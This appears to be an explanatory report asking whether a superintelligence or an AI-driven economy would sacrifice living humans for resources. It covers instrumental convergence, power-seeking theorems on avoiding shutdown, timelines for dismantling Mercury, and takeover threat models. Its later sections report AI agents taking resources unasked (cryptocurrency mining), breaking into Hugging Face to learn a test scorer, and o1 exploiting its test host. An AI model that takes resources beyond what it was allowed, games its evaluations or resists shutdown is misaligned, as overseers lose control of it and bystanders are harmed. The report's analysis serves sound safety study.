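# Would a technological singularity sacrifice the people now alive, and whose interests would it serve?

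## What does it mean to say that a singularity could sacrifice the living?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines improve machine intelligence so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction or control. Mathematicians, engineers and novelists have written about the possibility since the 1950s, often with the same worry. The people alive when such a period begins will need food, water, land, breathable air and some way of paying for them. Machines need matter, energy and space, so they would compete with people for largely the same resources. If machines, or the people who own them, came to control most of those resources, they might use them for more computers, higher profits, or room for minds that somebody ranks above human ones. People now living could then lose what they need to survive, for the sake of a future that excludes them.

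"Sacrifice" is a slightly awkward word here because it implies knowingly giving up one thing for another. A government that decided to let better minds replace humanity would be making a sacrifice, mostly of other people's lives. But if the market price of electricity rose beyond what households could pay, nobody would have decided to sacrifice them. The word is still useful if it covers every case in which existing people (everyone alive when the transition begins, including children) lose their lives or their means of living to ends that are not their own.

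A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every cognitive task, including planning and persuasion. An AI is aligned if it pursues what the people it answers to intend or value, and misaligned if it does not. This definition doesn't specify who those people are, so an aligned AI could serve one company's shareholders perfectly while leaving everyone else worse off. A digital mind is a computer system that has experiences, whether engineers build it from scratch or copy it from a human brain. Philosophers dispute whether any computer could have experiences, and the answer matters a good deal to the question of this report.

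### Three routes

A superintelligence whose only aim was to make the most accurate possible map of the sky would need telescopes, computers to process the images and power to run both. To get that power, it could cover farmers' wheat fields with solar collectors without bearing the farmers any ill will. On this route, people die because a misaligned machine is indifferent to them. The odd choice of goal hardly matters if the instrumental convergence thesis is right that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

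Some critics think such fears project human motives onto machines. In an opinion piece for Arab News, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh argues that humans evolved under scarcity and tribal competition, and that an artificial mind need not inherit their appetite for dominance. He suggests it might even be kinder than people. He may be right about dominance, but the sky-mapping machine has no wish to dominate anyone, and people would still be safe around it only if it cared about them.

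An economy could also sacrifice people without any misaligned machines. If a data centre can earn ten dollars from a quantity of electricity for which a household could pay at most one, the data centre will get the electricity. If the same happens with land, water and metals, in a world where machines do all the work and most people have no wages, those people will be unable to buy what they need to survive. This could happen even if every AI faithfully served its owner and every transaction were legal.

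The sacrifice could also be deliberate. A company, a government or a movement might conclude that machines would live better lives than humans, that more machines than humans could live, or that more capable minds have a stronger claim to the future, and might act on that conclusion. Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity, even if humanity dies out. Better engineering would not prevent a deliberate sacrifice, because the machines would be doing what somebody wanted.

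The main reason to distinguish these routes is that they call for different defences. They can also combine. For example, rulers who no longer need workers or soldiers have less reason to keep them alive, and may then choose not to.

### From Turing to Joy

The idea that machines might end up in charge is older than the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes a 1951 text in which the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people would at some stage have to expect them to take control. The British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a paper that most writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual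 activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

In Good's argument, each improvement leads to the next, but this doesn't determine how quickly they follow. If each were harder to find than the one before, progress could slow to a crawl or level off. Good's concern with human survival is easier to overlook. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also famously remarked that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

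The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that condition hopeless. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a NASA symposium, gave the word "singularity" its present sense and predicted the event within thirty years. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought that locking it up would fail. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One day for the masters would be like 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would have ample time to devise advice that seemed helpful but led to the prisoner's release. He expected built-in rules to fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a weaker machine, and competitors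 would prefer the stronger one.

Vinge thought competition made the singularity unavoidable if it was possible at all, because any country that outlawed the machines behind it would only ensure that someone else got them first. He allowed that it might not be possible. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the hardware of his day could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power, and progress might stall before anything "woke up".

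Vinge named physical extinction as one possible loss and repeated the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler's remark that governments with such powers might decide they no longer needed citizens. He thought extinction might not be the most frightening outcome. A superhuman mind might contain many components of roughly human ability, some of which only process signals. If those components had experiences, they would be digital minds, and the transition could then sacrifice minds it had created as well as the people alive before it.

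Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, cast intelligent machines as humanity's offspring in the title of his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. He was also unusually blunt about what might happen to humans. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in Wired magazine by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought that side of his work to a wide public. It quoted a passage from Moravec's later book *Robot* that compares humans to the marsupials of South America, which flourished until a land bridge rose and slightly more efficient mammals arrived from the north. Moravec reasoned that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and incidentally drive the price beyond human reach. He thought there was some breathing room, because governments collect taxes and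 could use them to support people in style on what the robots produced, perhaps for a long while.

Joy set a darker passage beside this. He had read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before learning that Theodore Kaczynski had written it. Kaczynski was the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy called his actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning, which describes two possible futures. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite keeps control, and everyone else becomes a burden because their labour is no longer needed. A ruthless elite might kill them, and a gentler one might lower the birth rate. The kindest would keep them like livestock, with every physical need met and no freedom. That last case matters for the meaning of "sacrifice"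 because nobody in it dies.

Brown and Duguid replied to Joy's essay by recalling the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a small nuclear plant in every home and pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse. Neither prediction came true. This is a fair warning against confident dates, but it counts against Vinge's forecast more than against Moravec's mechanism, because whether a machine can outbid a person for a hectare of land depends on what each can earn from it.

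### Corporate and computational ends in *Accelerando*

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) depicts companies and computers using up the solar system. The essay *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* reprints the novel's decade-by-decade bulletins. In the early chapters, companies automate their legal departments, which create subsidiaries faster than tax authorities can send them demands. By the 2050s, law and neural computing have combined to produce self-aware corporations, which overtake humanity. A consortium of energy brokers breaks up Mercury, and the planet's matter becomes a cloud of small solar-powered computers orbiting the Sun. This is an early stage of a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical cloud of collectors that captures most of the Sun's light. Venus, Mars and the Moon are later broken up too.

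Earth survives for a while, but the thickening cloud blocks the light that plants need, and the minds in the cloud want more material. They judge the use of matter by computation per gram, and by that standard people of flesh and blood make very poor use of a planet. In the ninth chapter, *Survivor* (Stross, 2005), the remnant of recognisable humanity lives in hollow asteroids and spinning cylinders among the brown dwarfs. Earth is gone, and the solar system is closed to anyone who has a body.

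Capitalism also gives way to a set of resource-allocation algorithms that the characters call Economics 2.0. Marszalski (2021), in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, explains why humans cannot simply retrain for it. To compete, people must accept extensions to their minds that end the continuous thread of consciousness that made them persons. What remains trades very well, but it is only a log of bids and requests passing between software agents. Those who refuse the extensions stay human but poor. Marszalski concludes that joining such an economy is suicidal from a traditional human point of view.

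The refugees who settle at Saturn are poor only compared with their neighbours. They get free food, clothes, housing and power, and live in a society richer than any in history. But they have lost their planet and any say over what happens to it. Stross could have written a harsher story, but he gives the refugees somewhere to go and time to get there. The compiler of the reprinted bulletins considers the novel more optimistic than seems realistic. The novel isn't evidence that corporations would behave like this, but it does show how machines that took ordinary commercial motives far enough could dismantle a planet without anyone intending to harm the people on it.

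### Why the question became practical in 2026

Events in 2026 made it harder to treat all this as a thought experiment. In September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that a coordinated system of thousands of AI agents had produced a formal proof addressing the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Rafizadeh takes this as an early sign of what recursive self-improvement could make possible, and notes that some laboratory leaders think early superintelligence plausible within a few years. That inference goes further than the evidence supports, because proving a theorem does not feed Good's loop directly, as designing a better AI system would. Still, the two tasks are not far apart, since much of AI research consists of mathematics and programming. Informed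 people still disagree sharply about how fast capability will grow. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 29 September 2026) used language models to extract the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and 87 optimistic ones.

Koçak and colleagues paired optimists' arguments with pessimists' and found that the conclusions were incompatible in 82 per cent of the pairs. The disagreement came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, are both computer scientists who treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The arguments came from podcast guests, who are hardly a representative sample, and the method captures only the reasons they give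 in public. The study also bears on the living, because about 42 per cent of the value judgements in these arguments were implicit, a larger share than for any other kind of premise. Speakers seem to assume that everyone agrees on what is worth protecting.

### Better for whom?

They may not agree. Suppose ten people depend on the electricity from one power station to survive. If they keep it, each will enjoy 40 more units of wellbeing, for a total of 400. If a company instead takes the electricity to run a thousand digital minds, the ten people will die and each digital mind will enjoy one unit, for a total of 1,000.

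People who accept every number in this example can still disagree about whether the company's plan is better. Those who hold what philosophers call the total view add up the wellbeing, whoever has it, and prefer the plan by 600 units. Those who hold a person-affecting view ask which particular people gain or lose. The ten lose 40 units each. The thousand would never have existed without the plan, so leaving the station alone would have harmed nobody, and on this view the plan is much worse.

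The impersonal count favours machines only if they are conscious. In a 1998 conversation that Joy overheard, the philosopher John Searle insisted that robots could not be. If Searle was right, the thousand minds enjoy nothing, so the company's plan scores zero and the ten people should keep their electricity on either way of counting.

Now suppose that ten of the thousand are copies of the ten people, made from their brains just before the lights went out. The computer designer Danny Hillis, whom Joy quotes, said he was as fond of his body as anyone but would take a silicon one if it let him live to 200. On his view, the ten have survived in new bodies, though with one unit ahead of them instead of 40. On the view that a copy is a new person, the ten are dead, and their copies are no more them than the other 990 are.

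## Why would a superintelligence take the matter and energy people live on?

In the power-station example, any merit in the company's plan came from the thousand digital minds. A misaligned superintelligence might take the same electricity for something that benefits nobody, such as the map of the sky, without considering the ten people's lives. This would threaten everyone alive only if machines with very different goals wanted enormous amounts of energy and matter and could get them quickly.

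### From chess to the power supply

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential argument that a superintelligence would seek matter and energy. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he claimed that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm, because any sufficiently advanced system would have the same few "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

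Omohundro's favourite example is a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as possible. Being unplugged would stop it from winning games, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to resist being reprogrammed to care about draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. Faster computers would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argued that the same reasoning could lead it to break into computers and rob banks. He added that a system would want resources early, because it could then use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them. If other people already held the resources, it might trade for them, but it might also steal or kill.

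Few goals require chess books, but almost every goal requires space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy available to do work (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). Like the sky-mapping machine, the chess robot would have no reason to leave a household its electricity.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) separated two claims that this story combines. He first defended the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, a machine could be brilliant at planning and have no goal except calculating the digits of pi, so its intelligence is no guarantee of kindness. He then argued for instrumental convergence, that agents with many different final goals would tend to pursue the same means, and listed five: survival, the preservation of goals, better reasoning, better technology and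 more resources. He disliked calling these "drives", because people can pursue a means without feeling an urge to do it, as when they file tax returns to stay out of trouble.

Even a machine with a modest goal could use a great deal of matter and energy. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but a machine that maximises expected success will continue as long as it has no better use for the resources and checking has no downside. Similarly, a machine whose goal concerned only one small region of space could use the matter of other stars to defend it. The argument assumes that the machine maximises; one that needed only a 99 per cent chance of having 32 paperclips could stop after the first count.

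Bostrom also admitted that expansion might not be worth the effort for agents without the technology to make it easy, and that rivals of similar power would complicate his argument in ways nobody fully understood. His argument that a superintelligence would seek resources without limit is strongest for a single one with no serious competitors and with spacecraft that can copy themselves. Expansion would then take so little effort that even a tiny benefit would justify taking more.

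The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known summary of the argument in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), writing that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He had already supposed that the AI had molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and could rearrange the solar system unopposed. Taken literally, the remark is weak because human bodies would be a poor source of atoms. All eight billion together weigh less than half a billion tonnes, while Earth weighs about six billion trillion.

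Yudkowsky later argued that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, which is whatever the machine could otherwise have made. This version of the point is better because it covers the fields, rivers and sunlight that keep a person alive as well as the person. The economist Caplan (2016), replying to a list of Yudkowsky's claims that included this one, granted that AIs are not "automatically nice".

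### What the power-seeking theorems prove

So far the argument relies on examples, and some critics suspect that these attribute human ambitions to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, simple models of choice in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that collects the most reward over time.

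They defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here R is a reward function, V* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescales the rest to a reward per step.

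Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets that state's reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the dead end has a power of 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states to stay in, it will choose the better one. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so a state that offers this choice has a power of 2/3.

Turner and colleagues defined what agents "tend" to do by taking a reward function and shuffling its values among the states in every possible way. They proved that if one action gives an agent a copy of every option another action offers, plus others, the first action is optimal for at least half of the shuffles. For example, suppose an agent could end up in one of four states, one of which is being switched off. Whatever the four rewards are, only a quarter of the shuffles assign the largest to being switched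 off. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid being switched off in the other three-quarters.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved a bound of three-quarters for a toy environment of this kind, and showed that more options can strengthen the tendency. It suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately would be best under perhaps one reward function in a million.

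These results answer the charge that the argument projects human motives onto machines, because they don't assume anything like ambition. But "most" here means most ways of shuffling the rewards, and developers do not choose goals by shuffling. A company that rewards a system for switching off when asked has deliberately picked one of the rare reward functions that don't favor avoiding shutdown. The model also contains only one agent, so it can show that the agent would avoid shutdown and keep its options open, but not that it would take land from people.

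Trained policies also differ from optimal ones. Turner and Tadepalli partly addressed this by extending the results to many decision-makers that are not optimal, provided their goals can vary across a suitable range. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint that relies on these theorems, still leaves open whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as a cost. It also cites Turner's later warning that trained systems do not generally optimise the reward used to train them.

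The philosopher David Thorstad, another critic of these theorems, stresses that their conclusions fall far short of catastrophe, because an agent can find some power useful without seeking anything like enough to disempower humanity. Bostrom's point that resources become easier to acquire as technology improves is a possible reply, but it is an argument about technology that does not follow from the theorems.

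### A machine with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow attacks the thesis more directly, pointing out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and stockpile resources on the way to the shop.

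Gallow then imagines a superintelligence called Sia about whose desires we know nothing. For each complete way the world could be, he draws a number at random, independently of the others, to represent how much she likes it. In a single decision between any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, so she is no more likely to prefer taking humanity's resources than leaving them alone.

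Gallow does find some biases. If there are more than two options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. When she faces a series of decisions, she tends to keep her present desires and to favour choices that lead to further choices. This last bias resembles Turner's result, but Gallow shows that it need not protect even Sia's own life. Suppose she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and that each time she survives she gets the same choice again. If her desires are random, she will usually prefer to play, because many more possible plans begin that way. Also, an act that a bias makes more likely than some alternatives can still be very unlikely.

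How much this damages the argument depends on how well random desires represent a machine's desires. Gallow's model gives unrelated desirability scores to a world with a thousand paperclips and an otherwise identical world with a thousand and one, so hardly any desire drawn this way is a desire for more of anything. But companies often try to give their systems goals that call for more of something, such as profit, proved theorems or games won. A machine with such a goal can nearly always use more energy. Gallow's single-decision cases also leave out the main reason for getting resources, which is to use them later.

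This reply saves the argument but makes it less general. Omohundro and Bostrom hoped to predict what a machine would seek while knowing almost nothing about its goals. If the prediction holds mainly for machines with open-ended goals and few constraints on how they pursue them, we need to know whether training produces such machines. Gallow reaches a similar conclusion when he calls for less armchair speculation and more empirical work.

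### How quickly waste heat would build up

Suppose a superintelligence has an open-ended goal and factories that can build more factories. It would probably start building on Earth, where its factories are. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can only get rid of extra heat by becoming warmer and radiating more into space.

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, about 6,000 times as much. If human energy use grew 2 per cent a year, it would reach 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight in about two centuries. Energy use would reach that level in about six years if machines doubled it every year.

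| Yearly doublings | Power used (watts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1% | 0.8 °C |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 17% | 12 °C |
| 13 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 137% | 69 °C |

The warming figures are rough estimates of how much Earth would have to warm to radiate the extra heat. They leave out feedbacks such as melting ice, which would probably make the early figures higher.

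One per cent of absorbed sunlight is about 2.4 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that human activity between 1750 and 2019 added a net heating of about 2.7 watts per square metre. Six years of doubling would therefore add nearly as much, and a seventh year would double the heat added. Waste heat would equal absorbed sunlight after between twelve and thirteen doublings, and agriculture would fail well before then.

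The example assumes the energy comes from nuclear reactors or from space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway, but they take up land. The example also assumes nothing interrupts the doubling. A machine indifferent to people might still slow down to keep its own hardware cool, but computers can run at temperatures that would kill wheat.

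Earth also has too little fuel for very large projects. Fusing all the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in the oceans would release about as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a day. The Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 20 trillion times what humanity uses, and collectors in orbit could radiate their waste heat into space. An expanding machine economy would thus have good reasons to leave Earth's surface, but its next source of energy would be the sunlight people depend on.

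### Taking Mercury apart

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a timetable for building a Dyson swarm to power the launch of probes to other galaxies in their 2013 paper "Eternity in Six Hours". They proposed dismantling Mercury, which is close to the Sun, rich in metal and small enough for material to escape its gravity fairly easily.

The process begins with a square kilometre of solar collectors on Mercury. Their energy powers mining machines and launches material into orbit, where factories turn it into more collectors, which power more mining. Most of the collectors are thin mirrors that reflect sunlight onto central power plants. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the system would turn a third of the light it caught into useful energy and use a tenth of that energy to lift material. They also assumed that half of Mercury would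 be usable and that each batch of material would take five years to become working collectors. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to about four kilograms per square metre, which is more than enough for a mirror.

On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four. The collectors must double about 55 times to grow from one square kilometre to the whole sphere, or once every seven months on average. Starting with an array a tenth the size would add only three or four doublings, but if each doubling took two years, the job would take 110 years.

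Nobody has mined another planet, let alone with machines that build and repair themselves, so 31 years is best read as what the physics might allow. Dust, worn-out equipment or a shortage of some minor ingredient could slow the loop a lot. But even the slower version would finish within a long human lifetime.

A swarm at Mercury's distance would catch sunlight on its way to Earth. If the collectors spread evenly, as fast as Mercury's mass left the planet, Earth would lose almost no sunlight for 27 years, a few per cent in the 28th, and most of the rest in the final two or three. The loss would come late because the swarm would grow by repeated doubling, and the last doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones combined. Astronomers would see Mercury shrinking long before then, but harvests would show little effect until near the end.

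Once the sphere was complete, photosynthesis on Earth would stop. Whether Earth also froze would depend on how much of the swarm's waste heat reached it as infrared radiation. Either way, people would have only stored food and whatever they could grow under lamps. The builders could leave a gap for Earth and lose little energy, but only if they wanted to.

### What present systems have done

There is some evidence that today's AI systems take resources nobody gave them. The developers of ROME, an AI agent that carries out tasks on computers, reported that during training it had used their hardware to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. Omohundro predicted that his chess robot would seek the same things, computing power and money. But the behaviour alone doesn't show that ROME had a plan for the money, because training by trial and error produces many odd actions and the agent may have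 stumbled on this one.

In a larger case in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It reported in August that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. Knowing how the scorer worked would help an agent score well, so this case is closer to instrumental reasoning than the one in the ROME report. The agents' narrow goal also led them to intrude on people who had nothing to do with the task.

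Both cases make it harder to dismiss Omohundro's drives as pure speculation, but they give much less support to the claim that a superintelligence would take everything within reach. The agents took computing time and access while developers were training or testing them to succeed at tasks, and we can't tell from either incident whether they would have kept acquiring more once they had enough to finish.

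## If sparing humanity is cheap, would a superintelligence do it?

Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. A superintelligence that had built a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight and still capture nearly all of the Sun's energy. Many people find it hard to believe that it would let eight billion people die to capture the rest.

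Counting only the energy that human bodies use understates what it would take to spare humanity. Each body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion need 800 gigawatts, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. But people get that energy from food, and crops turn well under 1 per cent of the sunlight on a field into food, so the world's cropland receives nearly 4,000 times the power that human bodies use. Industry, heating and transport need energy too, and Earth needs nearly all its present sunlight to keep its present climate.

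| What the machine leaves alone | Power (watts) | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for eight billion bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Humanity's present energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Sunlight on the world's cropland | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The machine could also move people into shelters and grow their food under lamps. If lamps and plants together turned 1 or 2 per cent of the electricity into food, each person would need 5 to 10 kilowatts. The machine would still give up a few thousand times less power than if it left Earth its sunlight, so a machine with only a weak preference for keeping people alive might well choose the shelters.

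### What sparing people costs, and when

Sunlight for Earth would be the last thing a superintelligence had to give up to spare humanity, although it is the sacrifice people usually cite. On the timetable for dismantling Mercury, Earth would lose almost no light for 27 years. After that, keeping a gap in the swarm for Earth's sunlight would take some engineering, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth and would have to keep moving out of the way. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, and unless the builders aimed it elsewhere, Earth could receive its usual sunlight plus nearly as much heat again from the swarm.

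The delay caused by sparing humanity would be a larger loss, and an earlier one. While Earth is the only industrial base, a superintelligence that keeps it habitable has to limit its waste heat or move its factories into space earlier than it otherwise would. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that this would slow it by something more like a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned. In its *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably cause a delay of less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

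A month's delay matters to a machine trying to acquire as much of the universe as possible, because cosmic expansion carries galaxies out of reach. The reachable region has a radius of about 16.5 billion light-years and loses roughly one light-year of radius every year, so its volume shrinks by about one part in 5.5 billion annually. If it contains about 4 billion galaxies, as Armstrong and Sandberg estimated, a year's delay loses three-quarters of a galaxy and a month's delay about a sixteenth. That sixteenth is about six billion stars, assuming 100 billion per galaxy, while the sunlight reaching Earth is less than a billionth of one star's output. Even so, six billion stars is only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of what the machine could eventually have.

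An AI loses much more by delaying if it is racing other AIs. Suppose each doubles its industry every year. If one pauses for a month, its industry will be about 6 per cent smaller than its rivals' for as long as the doubling lasts, and if it pauses for a year, its industry will be half the size of theirs.

The largest loss from sparing people could come before any of this, because they might switch the machine off, fight it, or build a rival superintelligence. If sparing them raised its chance of losing everything by one in a thousand, its expected gain would fall by a thousandth, which is more than five million times the loss from a year's delay.

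This risk should shrink as the AI gets stronger. Carl Shulman, a researcher who broadly agrees with Christiano, points out that a mature AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person, and that running them would not take many more resources than keeping the people alive. But a weaker AI couldn't do that. It might kill people during the struggle for control, even though a few years later it could have spared them using almost no resources.

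### The billionaire's $77

In 2024 Yudkowsky answered enthusiasts for rapid AI development who had claimed that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He pointed out that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion, and that if you took the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth and applied it to Arnault's wealth, you would get $77.18. If you asked Arnault for $77, he would probably say no, because being able to afford it easily doesn't give him a reason to pay.

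In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a fuller version, *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies their book. They point out that you could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you almost certainly don't. Most people also don't give the nearest anthill the small amount of sugar that would keep it in surplus. They argue that a superintelligence would use 800 gigawatts to keep people alive only if it cared about that, or about what would follow from it, more than about anything else it could do with the power. They add that it would start on Earth, where it could use the oceans as coolant, and that avoiding using up the planet would slow it down.

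The analogy with Arnault is weaker than it looks. He has good reason to refuse a stranger, because eight billion people could ask, and giving each of them $77 would cost more than $600 billion. A superintelligence would have only one humanity to spare. Arnault also does give money to charity. One of Yudkowsky's critics put the amount at around $100 million, enough for more than a million gifts of $77. He might well pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

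Yudkowsky's answer is that Arnault gives to causes he already cares about. Many things cost $77, and somebody who bought them at random would go broke after about two billion purchases, without getting to most of them. I think he is right, and a machine wholly indifferent to people would not spare them just because the solar system is large. But humanity differs from a random purchase because it built the machine, lives where the machine starts, and wrote most of what the machine learned from. Whether those facts would make the machine care depends on its psychology, which we can't infer from Arnault's wealth.

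The argument also works only if at least one superintelligence would keep taking more energy rather than stop at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky thinks companies will build one, because an AI that gives up easily is less useful. His example is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. During a hacking test, the server it was meant to break into failed to start. The model found an opening in the system that hosted the test, started a new copy of the server, and made it print the answer.

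A machine can be persistent without being greedy, though. HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex, took longer than necessary to finish games once it was sure of winning. Its developers tried penalising slow wins, but this either had no effect or made the program play worse. Its goal was to win, so once the win was safe, it gained nothing from winning faster. A machine with a goal of that kind might leave a lot of sunlight unused.

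### Could people buy their survival?

People might offer the machine something in return for their sunlight. The economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Sylvania trades 15 hot dogs for 30 buns, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

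This result assumes that the Sylvanians keep their kitchens. If Freedonia had workers to spare and too few kitchens, it could seize Sylvania's and make the 45 hot dogs there in 27 hours rather than 45. A superintelligence that could copy itself would have workers to spare but be short of energy and matter. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that getting people to produce what a superintelligence could make from $77 of sunlight would cost it many times $77, and the product would be worse. Peaceful trade does not guarantee a living either. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that there are fewer horses than there used to be, although horses can still pull carts.

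Matthew Barnett, one of Yudkowsky's critics, thinks this dismisses trade too quickly. He says the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but doesn't because it would lose more than it gained. A machine that killed people would likewise face resistance, and other AIs might stop trusting it because it preys on weaker parties. Since human bodies contain little of value, these drawbacks wouldn't have to be large to outweigh the gain.

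Barnett has a good case against the idea that a machine would attack people for their atoms. His argument is less reassuring about the machine's expanding industry, which could harm people by heating the planet even if the machine never attacked anyone. The argument also works best when several AIs of similar strength are watching each other, because human resistance alone would probably do little to deter a superintelligence.

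### Would slight concern be enough?

Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy them. Christiano replied that the interesting question was whether it would be that indifferent. He estimated that killing everyone would increase a superintelligence's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. If so, even a tiny preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the gain.

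A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that each year on things they barely care about, such as protecting wildlife or respecting other people's gods. Christiano thinks humanity would devote more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of any weaker beings it came across. Humans are our only example of minds clever enough to build a civilisation, and they are at least slightly kind, so he sees no basis for near-certainty that an AI would be a million times less kind.

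Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favours, couldn't reliably tell who their relatives were, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. An AI would not share that history. Christiano argues that if so many separate causes pushed humans towards kindness, another kind of mind probably has causes of its own. Language models, for example, learn to imitate people who are often kind, and their developers reward them for being helpful. *Comparative advantage and AI* includes a similar reason for hope, that building a language model is not like drawing a mind at random from all possible minds.

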